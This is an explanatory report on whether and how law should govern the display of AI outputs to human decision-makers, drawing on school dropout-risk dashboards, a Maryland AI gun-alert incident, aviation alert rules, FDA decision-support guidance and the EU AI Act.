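# Regulating how AI outputs are presented to human decision-makers

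## How an AI result reaches the person who decides

Schools, hospitals, courts and airlines use artificial intelligence (AI) mostly to advise people. A system produces an *output*, such as a score, grade, flag, recommendation or passage of text, about a pupil, patient or defendant, and a teacher, doctor or judge decides what to do about it. The *decision-maker* is the person who sees the output and has authority to accept, change or reject it. An *override* is a decision that departs from the output. Lawmakers rely heavily on *human oversight*, in which a person checks an AI system's outputs and can correct or stop them.

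The person who decides rarely sees an AI output on its own. It appears on a screen, in words and colours that somebody chose, perhaps with a percentage beside it or a list of reasons underneath. *Presentation*, or *display*, means everything that determines how the output reaches that person. Rules on accuracy and bias govern the output, but it is less settled whether the law should also govern the display. The answer depends largely on how much the display changes what people do.

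### From a score to a meeting

Early warning systems are programs that identify pupils at risk of failing or dropping out. Slightly more than half of US public high schools already had one, according to a 2016 report cited in *DMP_AI* (Yang et al., 2024). Some systems apply a simple rule, such as an alert when a pupil's average grade falls below a set level. Others use machine learning, in which a computer searches the records of past pupils for patterns associated with dropping out and applies them to current pupils.

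The US company Infinite Campus sells a machine-learning system. According to the company's online guide, *Early Warning*, the software uses data including attendance, behaviour, grades, test results and household demographics to give each pupil a single GRAD (Graduation-Related Analytical Data) score between 50 and 150. A low score means that the pupil shares more risk factors with past pupils who did not move up to the next grade.

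Someone has to choose the thresholds that turn scores into risk tiers. By default, the software puts the lowest-scoring 5% of pupils in a "high" risk tier and shows them in red. Those between the 5th and 21st percentiles are "medium" and yellow, and the rest are "low" and green. Because these cut-offs are percentiles, the label reflects a pupil's rank within the school. The tool therefore marks 5% of pupils red both in a school where nearly everybody graduates and in one where a third drop out. A counsellor can type in other cut-offs, but the defaults return when the tool refreshes.

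Nevada applies a different threshold to the same kind of score to allocate school funding. *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the state labels the lowest fifth of scores "At-risk" and in fiscal year 2025 paid schools an extra $3,294 for each such pupil, unless the pupil already counted under another category such as special education. A pupil at the fifteenth percentile of both school and state would therefore be yellow on a counsellor's default screen but labelled "At-risk" by the state. People chose both thresholds, and they could have chosen others. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) describes the choice between acting at a 51% probability of dropping out and acting at 90%, and reports that schools have no standard answer. A standard answer would be hard to set because the right threshold depends on the harm of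 missing a pupil, the burden of a needless meeting, and how many meetings the staff have time for.

The Kentucky Department of Education offers early warning software to districts free of charge (*Early Warning, Insights and Persistence to Graduation Data Tools*, 2025). The tool is in the counselling menu. A counsellor opens the list, sees a colour next to a pupil's name, and then calls the pupil in, rings the parents, starts a tutoring plan or does nothing.

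### One result, several displays

The same AI result can be displayed in many different ways, as an invented example shows. A school has 1,000 pupils, of whom 100 will drop out unless somebody steps in. A model computes each pupil's probability of dropping out, the school sets the threshold at 25%, and the tool flags the 150 pupils above it. Of the flagged pupils, 60 are among the 100 who will drop out without help.

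| | Will drop out | Will stay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| No flag | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

So 40% of the flags are right, but the tool wrongly flags 90 pupils and misses 40 who will drop out. It is still useful. A pupil picked at random has a 10% chance of dropping out, compared with 40% for a pupil with a flag and a little under 5% for a pupil without one. Hospitals have bought tools that perform worse. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites an outside evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used alarm for a life-threatening reaction to infection. The evaluation found that the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital patients.

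Suppose first that the school's screen shows a red "high risk" label. The counsellor sees at a glance whom to look at, but she does not learn that six in ten of the red pupils will stay. She also cannot tell a pupil at 26% from one at 85%, since both are red, while a pupil at 24% has no colour. The word "high" does not help her much either, because 40% is high compared with the school's average but still below even odds.

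If the label is replaced with the sentence "40 of 100 pupils with this flag left school," she has the odds and can see that a flag is wrong more often than right. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* explained its scores in a similar way, by how often similar pupils had graduated on time. But the sentence still treats all 150 pupils as one group, omits the 40 whom the tool missed, and is a good guide only if this year's pupils resemble the earlier ones.

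A third screen might place the pupil "in the top 15% for risk". This helps a counsellor with limited time because it compares pupils with one another, but it doesn't tell her how likely the pupil is to leave. A pupil could be in the top 15% at a school where ten pupils leave each year or at one where three hundred do.

The supplier could also accurately print "87% accurate" at the top of the page, since the tool classifies 870 of the 1,000 pupils correctly, but a tool that flagged nobody would be 90% accurate.

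None of these displays makes clear that someone chose the threshold before the counsellor logged in, and that this choice trades missed dropouts against wrong flags. If the school lowered the threshold until the tool flagged 300 pupils, 80 of whom were going to drop out, the number of missed dropouts would fall from 40 to 20 and the number of wrong flags would rise from 90 to 220.

### The elements of presentation

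Seven elements make up most displays: the source label, the format, the colour, the order, the default, the confidence figure and the explanation.

The source label names who or what produced the output ("AI", "algorithm", "your colleague"). It can affect the decision even when the output stays the same. Brookings' *Making AI work for schools* mentions an experiment in which teachers more often let a harsh grading error stand when it was labeled "AI".

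Format is the choice of a number, word, count or rank, together with the wording around it. The Nevada Independent gives Nevada's single cut-off in three formats: a score of 72 or lower, the 20th percentile, and "medium to high risk". A reader could easily mistake the 72 for a percentage. The Kentucky Department of Education's one-page guide for staff, *Early Warning Tool Overview*, likens the score to a credit score, "the higher the better". The comparison makes the direction of the scale easy to remember but doesn't show how large the risk is. The predicted event also changes with the wording. The supplier's guide refers mainly to promotion to the next grade, Nevada to graduating on time, and Kentucky to the risk of dropping out.

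Colour and order steer attention. Infinite Campus' tool lists pupils alphabetically by surname until someone re-sorts them, so a busy counsellor who starts at the top may not see the pupils at greatest risk first. Defaults, the settings a screen uses until someone changes them, can also hide pupils. The dashboard of another supplier, Munetrix, hides the "no risk" group until a user switches it on. If such a system works like the invented one above, some of the pupils it misses will not appear on the screen.

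A confidence figure, such as a margin of error, shows how far off the output may be, which is different from the probability of dropping out. Two pupils may both have a 40% probability, but the estimate is less certain for a pupil who has been in the district for three weeks than for one whose score is based on thousands of similar records. Infinite Campus recommends two years of data and warns that scores will shift during a district's first year on the system.

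The explanation gives reasons for the output. A counsellor who opens a pupil's page in the same tool finds separate scores for attendance, behaviour, curriculum and stability. The overall score also uses assessment results, visits to the health office, demographic factors and facts about the school and district, but the page shows no scores for these. The supplier says it omits them because a counsellor cannot change them. That is sensible for planning help, but it does not fully explain why the pupil is marked red, and it leaves out the demographic factors that a parent might most want to question. *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces* (Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia, 2024) discusses a related practice called "selective highlighting", the use of visual cues to stress some parts of an explanation and neglect others.

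The organisation that uses a system may also set part of how its results are displayed. In a simpler, rule-based product, JMC's *Setting Up Early Warning At-Risk in the Admin Dashboard* tells a school administrator to choose a risk level's colour, name and threshold. The European Union's AI Act calls whoever supplies an AI system the *provider* and whoever uses it, such as a school authority, the *deployer*. A display is often the work of both, which complicates any rule addressed to only one of them.

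### How people go wrong with machine advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when available evidence shows it is wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) separates two forms. In an error of commission, the user acts on bad guidance, as when a counsellor puts a thriving pupil on a dropout plan because the screen is red. In an error of omission, the user fails to act because no alert came, as when a counsellor overlooks a pupil with a month of absences because the label is green.

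In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate in view. The AI improved their results overall, but it also led them, at a rate of about 7%, to abandon a correct first judgement for a wrong one. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training and instructions do not prevent it. Newer evidence is a little more hopeful. Kahn and colleagues found that 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point were less prone to automation bias than comparable members of the public, though the study cannot show whether this is due to the academy's teaching or to the kind of person who enrols there. The *International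 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) holds that the strength of the bias appears to vary by task, accountability and interface, the last of which a display rule could change.

*Anchoring* means being pulled towards a number already seen. Researchers often measure it by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a counsellor first puts a pupil's risk at 20%, the tool shows 60% and she settles on 40%, she has given the tool a weight of (40 − 20) ÷ (60 − 20), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the tool, and 1 means she adopted its figure. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's number counted for nearly as much as the experts' own first estimates, and for more when time was short. Good independent advice deserves about half the weight, but moving halfway towards a bad number is dangerous. A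 counsellor who sees the score before she opens the file has no first estimate to compare it with.

People also err in the opposite direction by discounting a machine after seeing it make mistakes, a habit called *algorithm aversion*. In Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), participants played admissions officers forecasting how well business students would do, then chose whether a human's forecasts or a statistical model's would determine their bonus. Those who had watched the model forecast, and so had seen its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human.

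This makes it hard to design one display that works for every user. After reading "40 of 100 pupils with this flag left school", one counsellor may avoid treating a flag as a verdict, while another may decide the tool is useless, even though its flags are four times as accurate as picking pupils at random. Brookings draws a similar conclusion from research in schools, finding that the same tool can prompt deference or distrust depending on who uses it and how the system is framed.

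### Three kinds of rule and five positions

A *disclosure rule* requires someone to give certain information to the decision-maker or the person affected. For example, a supplier might have to tell schools how many of every 100 flagged pupils went on to drop out. A *design standard* specifies what a display must contain, look like or do. It might require every red label to have that count beside it in type of the same size. A *performance standard* sets a result that the person and the tool must reach together, without specifying the display's design. It might require counsellors using the tool to identify at least 70 of every 100 pupils who would otherwise drop out.

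The disclosure rule and the design standard can cover the same fact with different effects. A supplier might satisfy the disclosure rule by printing the count on page 30 of a manual, whereas the design standard requires the supplier to show it to the counsellor when she decides. Brookings' proposals for schools include something of each kind: published summaries of a model's known biases and limits, a system that pauses until a teacher or administrator approves its output, and supplier payments that depend on documented gains.

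People disagree about whether the law should govern the display of an AI output as it governs the output itself, and if so, by which kind of rule. Those who would regulate the display agree with Ibrahim and colleagues that evaluations of AI overlook harms arising in the interface. Advocates of disclosure would require that people get the relevant facts and leave them to draw their own conclusions. A third group would test the person and the tool together, and can cite Liu and colleagues, who want evaluators to follow a prediction through to the decisions and outcomes it leads to. Others would leave the display to professionals and suppliers, who know the work and can change a screen faster than a legislature can amend a rule. A final group would restrict the tool because they think some predictions about people should not inform decisions about them, however well the predictions are presented.

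## The case for regulating the display as part of the system

On the evening of 20 October 2025, software that scans security-camera images for guns sent an alert from Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. It had flagged an object in the hand of a 16-year-old who had been eating Doritos with friends after football practice. School safety staff looked at the image and cancelled the alert within two minutes. Police still came, pointed guns at the pupil, handcuffed him, searched him and found the Doritos bag.

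The case matters to people who want the law to govern displays because staff had corrected the software's mistake before anyone was harmed. A rule on accuracy would have addressed the mistake, but not how the school's principal learned of the correction.

### What happened at Kenwood

Baltimore County Public Schools introduced the software, made by the US company Omnilert, in 2023, and it now covers more than 7,000 cameras. According to the school system's *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), safety staff in the central office review each alert. If they validate it, they notify the police, and if they cancel it, nobody acts. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes".

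The software issued the alert at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, the district's director of school safety, a safety manager and a school-safety official from the county police had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

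Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated what the principal had seen. According to The Baltimore Banner, the principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The investigators wrote that zooming in on a phone could make a user miss the text announcing the cancellation. The principal reported noticing the cancellation only after a call with police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

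Accounts differ on why the software flagged a gun. A company spokesman told The Baltimore Banner that the lighting, the bag's colouring and the way the pupil held it were to blame. The inspector general's report attributed the alert to the position and angle of the pupil's hand, and to an item extending slightly beyond his fingers. Omnilert's monitoring team made the same error when it looked at the image and forwarded it to the district as a likely gun.

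The model made a false detection and the company's reviewers repeated it, but the district's staff had corrected both errors by 7:06. After that, the failure was in how people learned the alert's status. The principal acted on an alert that was eleven minutes out of date, and the patrol officers heard that there was a person with a weapon, but not that the report had begun as a cancelled computer alert.

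The display does not fully explain what happened. The district expects principals to take concerns to central safety staff, although its spokeswoman at first said that the principal had followed protocol. The inspector general could not confirm that administrators had attended training, because the district produced no attendance logs. In Charles County, another Maryland district that uses the same product, alerts go only to the security team, so a principal could not have misread one.

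Still, the inspector general did recommend a change to presentation, advising staff to use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. The investigators also advised the district to review how many people receive alerts (15 did that evening) and to train staff twice a year. The district told WMAR that it would adopt the recommendations (*State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*).

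Four students sued the county, the school board and Omnilert on 17 November 2026. According to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation*, they want a court to bar the county from using such systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. No court has yet tested their allegations. Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026) reports that they allege the principal sent the school's officer a screenshot of the footage. If so, a "cancelled" stamp on the image would have reached the officer, whereas a separate text message stayed on the principal's phone.

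### Why a rule on accuracy leaves a gap

The general argument starts from the fact that a decision-maker acts on what she sees. Two systems with the same model and the same error rate can therefore lead to different numbers of wrong decisions. For an alert like the one at Kenwood, the relation is simple:

wrongful responses = false alerts × share of false alerts on which somebody acts

Suppose a district has 1,000 false alerts, and in one case out of 100 somebody misses the cancellation and calls the police, which makes ten wrongful responses. A better model that halves the false alerts would cut that to five. Keeping the old model but making cancellations so plain that people miss only one in 1,000 would cut it to one. These figures are invented, and with others the better model would prevent more wrongful responses. But a rule on accuracy controls only the number of false alerts, not how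 often people miss the cancellation.

Reducing the first term also involves a tradeoff. A gun detector can send fewer false alerts by requiring more evidence before each one, but it will then miss more real guns. A clearer cancellation message has no such drawback unless the reviewers are wrong, in which case it would reassure people who ought to be worried.

Such a system routinely produces false alerts. Baltimore County's staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% of them required a call to the police. The lawsuit alleges that the software flagged the bag with 90% confidence. Most people would read that figure as a nine-in-ten chance of a gun, which is far higher than the system's record suggests. A system could fully comply with an accuracy rule and still mislead its users by displaying a number like that.

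Among researchers, Ibrahim and colleagues come closest to a general theory of such harms. They searched the computing literature for work on harmful interface design, screened 295 records and kept 27 articles. The harmful designs fell into four groups: deceptive tricks known as dark patterns, human-like features, misleading explanations, and interfaces so smooth that people act without thinking. They call a design harmful if its effects are harmful, whatever the designer intended. This definition would suit a regulator, who could act on a confusing cancellation message without having to prove that anyone intended the confusion.

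They also point out that many systems learn from their users' responses. If counsellors click mainly on the pupils at the top of a list, and the software treats clicks as a sign of relevance, the order of the list affects both whom counsellors meet this year and how the software scores pupils next year. An audit of the model before its release would not catch this. The review offers limited support for rules on professional tools, though, because only two of the 27 articles dealt with decision-support systems. Most concerned recommendation feeds and chatbots.

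Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman apply the argument to law in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, writing that "interface design is essential to legal AI governance". Their case studies are two opinions in which Kevin Newsom, a US appeals court judge, consulted chatbots about the ordinary meaning of disputed words. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, but a chat window shows one answer at a time, so a judge may not learn how much the answers vary. Nielsen and colleagues prefer existing open-source tools that run a question many times, display the spread of answers and keep a record that others can check. They worry most about hard cases, where an unsure judge may rely on the chatbot when it is most likely to fail.

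Neither group has shown that a legal rule would produce better displays than the market does. The advocates can turn for evidence to two industries that have regulated displays for decades.

### Cockpit alerts

The US certification rules for large aircraft (14 CFR 25.1322) sort crew alerts into three levels by how fast the pilots must respond, and assign each level a colour.

| Level | What the crew must do | Colour |
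|---|---|---|
| Warning | Notice at once and respond at once | Red |
| Caution | Notice at once and respond afterwards | Amber or yellow |
| Advisory | Notice, and perhaps respond afterwards | Any colour except red or green |

Warnings and cautions must reach the pilots through at least two senses, for example by using a light and a sound. Designers must minimise false and nuisance alerts. They must also limit other uses of red, amber and yellow in the cockpit, so that the colours keep their meaning. An alert must disappear when the condition that caused it ends.

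That last requirement is directly relevant to Kenwood, where the principal could still open the alert and study the video eleven minutes after staff had cancelled the alert. Under a school version of the rule, the link would have led to a notice that the alert had been cancelled.

The colour rule also reveals a weakness in school software. In a cockpit, red indicates how soon a pilot should act, whereas in Infinite Campus's dropout tool it marks a low rank within the school and implies no particular action. A counsellor who moves to a district with a different product, or just different settings, has to relearn what the colours mean.

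The manufacturer still decides much, including the wording of messages, the sounds and the screen layout. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes advice on acceptable ways to meet the rule, but a manufacturer may propose another.

### Medical devices and their users

Medicine relies less on fixed conventions and more on testing. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats the user interface as part of the device in its 2016 guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*. The interface includes every point where a user interacts with the product, such as displays, controls, labels and instructions.

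The manufacturer first identifies the critical tasks, meaning those in which a user's mistake could cause serious harm. It tries out early designs and revises them, then tests the final design under realistic conditions with people who resemble the real users. The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct user group. Observers record mistakes and near misses and ask the participants why they happened. There is no pass mark, but the manufacturer has to explain the remaining errors and show that further design changes would not sensibly reduce the risk.

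Fifteen people are usually enough to expose common problems. If one user in ten makes a mistake, the chance that at least one of the 15 will make it is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 79%. For a mistake that one user in a hundred makes, the chance is only 14%. A test of this size might well have revealed that people who zoom in on a phone miss a cancellation, if the testers had included a cancelled alert among the tasks.

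The guidance also ranks the remedies. Design changes come first, followed by protective measures such as alarms. Instructions and training come last because people forget what they have learned or never see the manual. A week after the incident, the remedies Baltimore County had announced were reminders and annual training, which belong to this last category.

### When advice counts as a medical device

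All this applies only to products that are legally devices. The FDA has decided whether software that advises doctors is a device based partly on the form of its advice.

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision-support software from the definition of a device. As set out in the statute and in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the guidance that interprets it, a software function escapes device regulation only if it meets four criteria:

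1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives one recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

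The first two criteria concern the software's inputs. The third and fourth concern how the software relates to the person reading its output, so presentation is relevant to them.

In September 2022 the FDA read the third criterion narrowly, citing automation bias. Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022), a transcript whose title refers to an earlier draft, records the agency's reasoning. The FDA held that users are more likely to accept a "single, specific, selected output" without further thought than an item from a list, and that urgency makes this bias worse because users have no time to consider anything else. It concluded that software giving one specific answer directs a doctor's judgement, while software giving a list of options supports it.

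The form of the output could therefore decide a product's legal status. A program could stay outside device regulation if it listed several treatments for an irregular heartbeat, even in ranked order, but not if it named only one. Software for time-critical decisions also failed the third criterion, and software that scored a patient's risk of a particular disease generally did too.

The distinction follows from what psychologists know about automation bias, but it is crude. A hurried doctor may take the first item on a ranked list just as readily as a single answer. A developer could also add an inferior second option just to avoid regulation. And sometimes only one treatment is sensible, so a longer list makes the display worse.

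On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced the guidance, and re-issued the new version on 29 January. A program that gives one specific output still fails the third criterion. But if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria, the agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements. The text in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) gives the example of a program that recommends one specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

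Lawyers disagree about how large a change this is. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes it as a significant departure under which single-recommendation software can count as a non-device, and notes that the FDA no longer strictly excludes risk scores. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency has kept its interpretation of the statute but chosen not to enforce it in these cases. Covington's reading fits the text better, and it means that later FDA leadership could withdraw this tolerance without new legislation.

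The agency also moved its discussion of automation and time pressure from the third criterion to the fourth, so the question is now whether the doctor has time to check the reasons, rather than whether urgent software directs her. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, uses pairs of examples to show that urgent tools stay regulated in practice. The new tolerance covers a program that predicts future heart attacks and strokes from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but not one that uses the same data to predict an event within 24 hours. An alarm for sepsis remains a device.

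| Output | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| List of options, no urgency | Outside device rules if it meets all four criteria | Unchanged |
| One recommendation | Device | Still a device, but no enforcement if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met |
| Risk score for a disease | Generally a device | May receive the same tolerance if the risk is not immediate |
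| Urgent alarm | Device, failing the third criterion among others | Device, failing the third and fourth criteria |

The new guidance omits the sentence about single outputs and automation bias, as FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* observes. The FDA still defines automation bias in the new text and still says that urgency increases it. According to the National Law Review, the agency defended several of the old positions as recently as January 2025, when it rejected a petition against them, so it cannot have thought the old position indefensible for long. The new guidance does not define "clinically appropriate", so developers must judge for themselves whether a single answer qualifies.

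For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the developer state in plain language the software's purpose and intended users, the data it needs, and how the developer built and tested it. The developer can put this information in the software or in the accompanying labelling, which a doctor may never open. The FDA also recommends that the output itself show relevant facts about the patient and what is unknown, such as missing or corrupted data. It warns against information overload, asks developers to put the facts that matter most to the decision first, and says that some may need to test with users whether their display works.

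A school dropout tool that followed this last recommendation would tell a counsellor, beside the score, that three months of a pupil's attendance records were missing. FDA rules don't apply to schools, and even in medicine the guidance is non-binding. It is used to sort programs that count as medical devices from those that don't. It has never forbidden a program to give a single answer, and a developer who wants to build one that does can seek approval for it as a device.

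### Do display rules age badly?

Critics say that writing a screen design into law will freeze it, and the FDA's experience gives them some support, since its preference for lists lasted a little over three years. A rule written today for coloured dashboards may make little sense once a counsellor gets her advice by talking to an AI agent.

Advocates reply that a rule does not have to describe a whole screen. The aviation rule fixes a few conventions, which have lasted, and leaves the rest to designers. A version from the 1970s covered only cockpit lights, and the FAA had to rewrite it in 2010 to cover sounds, vibration and electronic displays. But red still means "warning" and amber still means "caution", as they did in the old version.

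The two cases differ in what each rule fixed. The aviation colours indicate urgency, which matters to a pilot whatever technology produces the alert. The FDA's list was a proxy for whether the doctor would think for herself, and it became awkward wherever a single answer was plainly right.

A regulator can also require a function without specifying how it looks. In 2018 the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security criticised the Federal Emergency Management Agency over the software that state and local officials use to send public warnings. ExecutiveGov's *DHS OIG Report Underscores FEMA's Oversight on Alert & Warning System* reports that the agency did not adequately require vendors to include functions such as a preview or a way to cancel.

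Such rules are easier to apply in aviation than in education. Aviation has few manufacturers, a regulator that approves each design before it flies, and pilots who train on the particular aircraft. School software comes from many suppliers, and administrators can often change the colours and thresholds after buying it. To reserve red for urgent cases, school authorities would first have to agree on what counts as urgent for a pupil who may drop out two years from now. They would more easily agree that a cancelled alert should be marked as cancelled wherever someone opens it.

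## What the EU AI Act requires of displays used in schools

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the broadest law that covers how AI outputs are displayed. Its main duties apply to systems it classes as *high-risk*, in eight areas that include education, policing and border control. The supplier of a high-risk system must design it so that people can interpret and oversee its outputs, and a school that uses the system also has duties. Schools do not have to comply yet, because lawmakers postponed most of these duties in July 2026.

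### Which school systems are high-risk

Annex III, a list at the end of the Act, names four uses in education:

- deciding on admission, or assigning people to schools and courses
- evaluating learning outcomes
- assessing the level of education a person should receive
- detecting cheating during tests

A system is on the list if its provider intends it for one of these uses. The intended purpose includes claims in sales material, according to the text set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A provider that advertises a tool for marking exams therefore cannot keep it off the list by disclaiming that use in the manual.

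The European Commission, the EU's executive, interprets the second category more narrowly than its wording suggests in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Software that proposes marks counting towards a final grade is high-risk, but a tutoring program that gives feedback as pupils learn is not. The Commission also excludes platforms that track pupils' progress and give teachers insights. On that reading, the dropout dashboards described earlier would probably fall outside the category, unless a school used the score to decide which course a pupil took or whether she moved up a year. A gun detector like the one at Kenwood would probably fall outside the education list too, since the Commission excludes software that monitors corridors and cafeterias for bullying.

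This reading is open to challenge because the Act's wording covers evaluations used "to steer the learning process", and an adaptive tutoring program uses its results that way.

According to the Commission, a provider cannot take a system off the high-risk list by adding a teacher who approves its output. Placement software remains high-risk even though teachers may override its recommendations, because it could still put pupils in the wrong class. The FDA, by contrast, exempts some medical software partly because a doctor can check the basis for its recommendations.

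Article 6(3) does exempt a listed system if it meets one of four conditions. The Commission gives an example from schools for each.

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | A calculator that averages marks the teacher has given |
| Improving finished human work | A checker that finds ambiguous questions in a teacher's exam |
| Detecting patterns or deviations in past decisions | A tool that flags a sudden change in how a teacher marks |
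| Preparing for an assessment | A tool that suggests questions for judging a pupil's readiness |

The exemption never covers *profiling*, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics or behaviour. The Commission expects AI systems used in education to involve profiling often. Providers judge for themselves whether their system is exempt, but they must document their reasoning and register the system.

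The way software presents information can affect whether it qualifies for the AI Act's exemption for narrow procedural tasks. Sorting school applications by year group is such a task. In an example about visa files, however, the Commission exempts the software only if it does not hide documents, rank them by merit or label them "useful" or "less useful".

Whether the person or the machine judges first can also matter. In another of the Commission's examples, a proctor notices suspicious behaviour during an online test and then asks an AI system to confirm or reject the suspicion. The Commission would exempt that system because it improves on work a person has already finished, whereas software that detects the cheating itself is high-risk. The Commission may drop the example, which is hard to reconcile with the profiling rule because the software analyses one pupil's typing to judge her conduct.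 If the example stays, some suppliers could avoid the Act's display rules by having a person judge first.

### The duties, applied to a grading tool

Suppose a supplier sells a tool that reads final-year history essays and proposes a mark out of 20. A teacher confirms or changes the mark, which counts towards the pupil's diploma. The tool is high-risk under the Act, and five of the Act's articles affect how its marks are communicated to people.

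| Article | Who must act | Main duty | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Supplier | Make outputs interpretable and provide instructions | Broad design standard, plus a disclosure rule |
| 14 | Supplier | Build the system so that people can oversee it effectively | Broad design standard |
| 26 | School authority | Assign competent overseers and notify pupils | Neither, except that the notice is a disclosure rule |
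| 27 | School authority | Assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use | Neither |
| 86 | School authority | Explain the AI system's role in a decision on request | Disclosure rule |

Article 13 requires the supplier to make the tool transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. A mark of "12" alone would hardly meet this requirement if nobody could tell whether it measured historical knowledge or the quality of the prose. The instructions must also give the tool's expected accuracy, its known risks and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups, such as pupils writing in a second language. But the deployer is the school authority, so the accuracy figure can stay in a file at head office while the teacher sees only the mark.

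Article 14 goes further into the design. The supplier must build the system "with appropriate human-machine interface tools", in the words of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The supplier must enable the overseer, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it
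- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system

*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), an analysis of the Act's wording, counts 12 separate requirements in the article. It lists unsuitable interfaces and automation bias as separate risks. A supplier could address automation bias by adding a warning while leaving a confusing screen unchanged.

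The supplier of the grading tool must at least provide a way to change the mark, a way to stop the tool, help in interpreting the output, and something that keeps the teacher aware of automation bias. It can build an oversight measure into the software or specify one for the school to carry out. For example, if it wants teachers to read each essay before seeing the AI mark, it could hide the mark until the teacher enters her own, or tell teachers in the manual to read the essay first.

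Article 26 obliges the school authority to follow the manual. The authority must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor how the tool performs, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must tell pupils that it uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about them, but it does not have to show them the screen or the proposed mark.

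Under Article 27, public bodies and private bodies providing public services must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They have to describe who will be affected, what could go wrong, how oversight will work and how people can complain. They send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices products. The assessment might lead a school to ask for a better display, but Article 27 does not require one.

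Under Article 86, a pupil who fails because of a mark based on the tool's output can afterwards ask the school for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and for the main elements of the decision. She has this right if the decision had legal or similarly significant effects and she believes it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. To answer her honestly, the school would need to know how much the AI mark influenced the teacher, which the log may not show.

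A school authority can also become the provider under Article 25 if it adopts a general-purpose chatbot to mark exams, a purpose the chatbot's maker did not intend. It would then have to meet Articles 13 and 14 for a chat window it did not design.

### What the Act leaves open

These articles do not specify whether the teacher sees the AI mark before she reads the essay. The mark box may be blank or already filled in, and the accuracy figure need not appear beside it. The supplier can show the mark in red or black, with or without reasons, as long as the teacher can interpret it. The Act also does not set a minimum time per essay.

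These choices could change a pupil's result. Suppose the pass mark is 10 and a teacher would give an essay 12 on her own, but the tool proposes 6. She gives that figure half the weight and settles on 9, so the pupil fails. This could happen even if she knew all about automation bias. Because her mark differs from the tool's, the log would record an override, which an inspector might take as evidence that oversight was working. If she had been required to enter her own mark before seeing the tool's, the 12 would at least have been on record.

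Article 14 is more specific about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. The deployer generally may not act on a match until two competent people have separately verified it. For exams that decide a diploma, lawmakers could have required a second marker, or required a person to mark first without seeing the AI's mark, but they left the supplier to judge which measures are appropriate.

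### When the duties apply

The duties were to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed this to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review.

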